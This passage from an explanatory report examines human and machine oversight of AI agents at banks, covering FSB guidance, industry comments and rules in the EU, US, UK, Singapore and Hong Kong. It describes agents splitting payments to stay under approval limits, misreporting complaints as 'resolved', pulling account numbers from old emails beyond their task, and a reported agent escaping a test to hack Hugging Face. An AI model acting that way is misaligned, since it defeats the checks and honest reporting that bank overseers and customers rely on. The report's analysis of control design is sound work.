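The FSB also suggests that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it. This would address a weakness at BNY, where the team that judged some of the payments agent's rejected responses correct also seems to have run the agent. The bank should record who is responsible for oversight at each stage and train them for it.

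### When a run of approvals is suspicious

The FSB suggests that banks study reviewers' decisions to find out whether oversight works. If reviewers always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping, the bank should investigate. It should also investigate if their overrides suggest a widespread mismatch between what the agent does and what the bank wants. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* supports this kind of analysis and adds that the results may show that a firm has chosen the wrong form of oversight.

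A perfect approval record is hard to interpret, because a careful reviewer checking a very accurate agent would also approve almost everything. The table shows how likely a careful reviewer is to approve every item in a long series, assuming that errors occur at random and that she catches 60% of them and never rejects a correct item.

| Agent's error rate | Chance she approves 400 in a row | Chance she approves 2,000 in a row |
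|---|---|---|
| 5% | Less than 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 89% | 55% |

A run of 400 approvals is strong evidence that a reviewer is rubber-stamping if the agent gets one item in 20 wrong, but even 2,000 in a row are little evidence of it if the error rate is one in 2,000. The bank therefore has to estimate the agent's error rate separately, for example by having someone else check a random sample.

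Records of how reviewers work can settle some cases faster than statistics can. If an officer approved 60 payments in four minutes without opening any customer instructions, the records are enough to show that she wasn't checking the payments.

### Approval before money moves

The FSB's draft names no amount above which an agent's payment should need human approval, so each bank has to choose one.

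An AI agent can easily get round a limit on single payments, even by accident. Suppose it may pay up to £50,000 without approval, and a supplier is owed £540,000. The agent could send 12 payments of £45,000 without any officer seeing them. If its instructions are to pay suppliers promptly, and large payments wait a day for approval, splitting the invoice serves that goal. The Express Tribune quotes the FSB's final guidance as warning that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A second limit, on the total the agent can send to one recipient in a day or week, would catch this. The audit trail that the FSB also recommends would reveal the split payments, but only after the money had gone.

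Value is also a crude measure of risk. Moving £40,000 between a company's accounts at the same bank is easy to undo the next morning, but sending it to a new account abroad may be impossible to undo. JPMorgan Chase proposes that banks consider an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders when they decide where an agent must stop. Banks would forbid some actions, require approval from one or two people for some, and place additional controls on others. A payments agent might be forbidden to change its own limits, need approval to pay a new account, and be free to pay a known supplier within a daily total.

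The draft also suggests human approval when an agent takes a step outside its original task. Suppose an agent has to pay a £200 invoice, finds that the supplier's account is closed, and searches old emails for another account number. A person should probably review the payment, even though the sum is small, because the agent is now deciding who should receive the money.

### Monitoring by machines

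The FSB accepts that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous, or that AI may have to do it. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a bank's agents handle 5,000 cases a day and take 200 steps in each, or a million steps a day. At five seconds a step, reading them all would take about 1,390 hours, or nearly 200 people working seven hours each. If a monitoring system flagged one step in 1,000 and a person spent three minutes on each flag, the work would take 50 hours, or about seven people. The bank would still need someone to check a sample of the unflagged steps.

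The FSB gives examples of what to monitor, such as an agent querying databases or opening customer records that its task doesn't require. A bank can also record the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools it used and what it counted as success. The definition of success matters because an agent that counts a complaint as "resolved" once it has sent a reply might report excellent results while customers remain unhappy.

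The FSB suggests setting triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, based on performance measures or users' requests. For example, a bank might let an agent act alone as long as a weekly sample of 500 cases turns up no more than two errors. If it turns up six, a person has to approve every action until engineers have found the cause. The draft also lists closer human oversight as one way to compensate for poor test results, often as a temporary measure while the bank fixes the underlying problem.

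The FSB holds the institution and individuals ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. JPMorgan Chase distinguishes accountability from oversight. Accountability means an identifiable person owns the system, its approved use and its controls. Oversight means the mechanisms for reviewing, questioning or stopping what the system does. An executive can therefore be accountable for an agent without approving anything it produces. Her accountability gives her a strong reason to pay for controls that stop bad payments, which accountability alone won't do.

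### What the industry asked for

The FSB describes its voluntary practices as a menu, not an international standard, and says a bank that follows them must still obey local law. The practices may still have considerable influence. Even a supervisor that cannot fine a bank for ignoring them can ask why it did so. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects them to shape how supervisors work. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, which represent US and foreign banks, wrote in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that regulators around the world would find the practices instructive.

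Financial firms had until 22 July to comment on the draft, and their trade associations, including UK Finance (2026), broadly supported it. Miller (2026), in *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board*, reported that members of the American Bankers Association found it "directionally sound".

GFMA agreed with most of the draft but asked the FSB to avoid wording that might seem to require human oversight for every use of AI. It argued that for low-risk and internal tools, automatic controls, alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models may work as well and be easier to sustain than manual steps that add no value. It also wanted supervisors to judge human oversight by "whether it is effective in practice", not by whether a review step formally exists.

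GFMA's members have an interest in the first request because they would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but the second could cost them money. A bank whose officers approve everything in two seconds would fail GFMA's test even though it has a formal review step. The test would also require banks to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, and few banks seem to publish that figure.

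JPMorgan Chase took a similar view but defended human approval more firmly. It called human-in-the-loop oversight "an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions", but warned that human review has practical limits when several agents work together. Banks should therefore add automatic controls that check an action before it takes effect. They should also be able to suspend an agent, and the agent should be able to return to a known safe state when something it depends on fails. For instance, if a payments agent loses its connection halfway through a batch, it should stop and hand the batch to an employee, because trying again might pay some people twice.

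JPMorgan Chase disagreed with one small point in the FSB's draft, which lists, among the steps that institutions take, requiring a person to intervene when a language model starts to produce offensive, illegal or inappropriate text. The bank replied that effective oversight need not always involve a person intervening in real time. This is reasonable for a chatbot, since a filter can block an insult before the customer reads it, while a person would usually intervene too late.

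In its final guidance of 15 October, the FSB dropped the idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees", which GFMA and JPMorgan Chase had opposed. But it also strengthened its recommendations on agents and called for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses. The Express Tribune reports that the FSB was responding to comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks agents carry. Policymakers had also become more worried after a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

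According to DIGIT, the final version still allows lighter controls for smaller firms and lower-risk uses. It also lists the loss of staff skills as a risk, which BNY may face as fewer of its staff repair payments by hand.

### The rules in December 2026

Binding rules on AI oversight have more gaps than the FSB's list of options. Several of the firmest requirements for human approval predate modern AI and apply regardless of the software a firm uses. For example, US rules require a principal to approve options accounts and an analyst to certify her research.

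Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires banks that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the FSB's criteria of ability and authority, but neither article mentions reviewers' incentives.

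The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The EU has postponed the duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will not require a loan officer to approve each score. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, comes closer to requiring a person in each credit decision, although it has exceptions.

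The AI Act's coverage of credit models is disputed. GFMA cites a March 2026 opinion in which the European Central Bank called for exempting generalized linear models because people can readily interpret them. These include logistic regression, the type of model that scored the nurse's loan application. The exemption would free many traditional scorecards from the act's oversight duties, but a refused applicant could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

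**United States.** In April 2026, three banking regulators replaced their 2011 model risk guidance, known as SR 11-7. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank can use it for a model that predicts loan defaults but needs other guidance for an AI agent that handles payments. Neither version requires a person to approve each output.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, lists AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The report creates no new duties, so a broker can decide that some agents need no human approval, as long as it follows existing supervision rules.

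**United Kingdom.** British regulators rely mainly on rules that apply to all technology. The most important here is the senior managers regime, which makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. A regulator can penalise an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area, so she may later have to explain why her controls were reasonable. Neither the regime nor the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk require anyone to approve an AI system's outputs. Data protection law separately lets people ask for human intervention in significant decisions that software made alone.

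**Singapore.** In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines would make the board and senior managers responsible for governing AI. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters and apply controls to match, including human oversight. The authority's deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, led the FSB's work on AI, which may help explain why the two approaches are so similar.

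Hong Kong's regulators have come closest to asking for human approval of AI output itself. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, to make sure the output was accurate and not misleading. That November the Securities and Futures Commission went further for investment firms. It classed investment advice, recommendations and research produced with language models as high-risk, and expected a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reached the user.

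| Rule or guidance | Legal force | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | A real part in significant decisions, or review on request under some exceptions |
| US model risk guidance | Guidance; excludes generative AI and agents | Testing and monitoring of models |
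| FINRA's 2026 report | No new duties | Consider where agents need human approval |
| UK senior managers regime | Binding now | A named executive is accountable |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | Board accountability, and oversight according to risk |
| Hong Kong circulars of 2024 | Supervisors' expectations | Review of some generative AI output before customers rely on it |
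| FSB's sound practices | Voluntary | Oversight according to risk, with approval triggers for agents |

Hong Kong's circulars are the only entries in the table that single out generative AI's output for review before a customer relies on it. They were written for systems that produce text. A person can read an investment recommendation before a client does, and the delay does little harm. But an agent that queries a database, compares two records and drafts a payment takes many small actions, and most of them are not worth a person's time to review.

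### Doubts about approving every action

Supervisors have become doubtful about human approval on that scale. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech that it was unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. The Bank has also discussed the limits of human oversight at roundtables with firms and in its AI Consortium, a group of officials and people from industry and elsewhere.

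The objection is partly that review would take too many people. In the example of a million steps a day, 200 people would have to work full time to give each step five seconds, and they would probably approve nearly every step. Review could also make each case too slow. If an agent needs approval at each of 200 steps and each approval takes a minute, a single case takes more than three hours, and the bank might as well have an employee do it.

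A third difficulty is that a single step can look harmless even when the whole sequence is not. An agent might look up a customer's address, change the phone number on the account and then request a new security code. Each action is routine, but together they are what a thief would do to take over an account. A reviewer who sees the steps one at a time, mixed with thousands from other cases, would have trouble noticing the pattern. Software that follows the whole sequence is more likely to catch it.

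Those who want to keep human approval mostly don't dispute this. JPMorgan Chase wants a person to approve irreversible or high-impact actions, and the FSB wants risk to determine when approval is required. Jagdeep Sahota, the payments consultant who advised holding back, was talking about models that decide independently to move money, not about every step before the payment. These positions are all compatible with Breeden's, because an agent could carry out 199 steps alone and stop before the last one, which sends the money.

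This compromise works only if the final approval covers the right things. An officer who sees a completed payment order may not know that the agent took the account number from an unverified email at step 40. The bank could show her where each important fact came from and mark anything the agent had changed. It could also stop the agent when it first replaces a stored account number, because a person can check that number more easily than a finished order that depends on it.

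The harder disagreement is about which actions are high-stakes. GFMA wants firms to decide this themselves, since they know their own business. That gives a bank some room to classify an action as low-risk because reviewing it would be expensive. A supervisor can limit this by asking for the losses and near misses in each category. The labels are wrong if most of the bank's costly errors come from actions it labelled low-risk.

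### Is human review standard?

Survey data indicate that financial firms have let few AI systems make decisions entirely alone. This is a much weaker claim than the common one that human review is standard practice in banking.

In their 2024 survey of UK financial firms, the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% already used AI. Firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey was done before AI agents became a serious option for banks, so its figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

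People did not necessarily review the other 98%. The 45% of uses that involved no automated decisions may have included tools that summarised documents or answered employees' questions, and employees may not check the summaries they read. Some of the uses that did automate decisions were designed to involve people only in critical or ambiguous cases. Under this approach, called human-on-the-loop oversight, most of a system's decisions can take effect without anyone seeing them.

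The survey also counted uses of AI, not decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems. One screens a million card payments a day with no human involvement, and the other 49 each produce 1,000 outputs a day that people read in full. Only 2% of the bank's systems are fully autonomous, but that one system makes about 95% of the bank's AI decisions, so people review only about 5% of them.

More recent statements from the industry also make "standard" look too strong, at least for agents. GFMA and JPMorgan Chase both told the FSB in July 2026 that many practices for governing agents "remain nascent and are not yet uniformly implemented". Their wording is nearly identical, and JPMorgan Chase said it supported many of the trade associations' comments, so the two statements are not quite independent. But banks have little reason to understate the maturity of their controls to an international watchdog,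 except perhaps to argue for flexible rules, which both were doing.

A proper test of the claim would survey banks on what share of each system's outputs a person approves before they take effect, how long each review takes and how many errors reviewers catch. It would report results separately for payments, loans, customer service and internal tools, because an overall average would combine systems with very different risks, such as an agent that can withdraw all the money in an account and one that books meeting rooms.

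### Agents that belong to customers

None of these figures covers the outside AI agents that customers use to manage their bank accounts. Several US banks restricted these agents in October 2026. A customer might ask one to find her cheapest upcoming bills, move money to cover them and pay them before she wakes up.

The bank did not build this agent, cannot test it and does not see its instructions. The bank can block the agent, let it read balances but not make payments, or ask the customer to confirm each payment. If she confirms, a person has approved the payment, but she is a customer, not a bank employee, and may be less likely than a payments officer to notice that a biller's account number has changed.

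Such restrictions are therefore weak evidence of how a bank oversees its own AI. A bank could block every outside agent and still let its own agents send payments without review.
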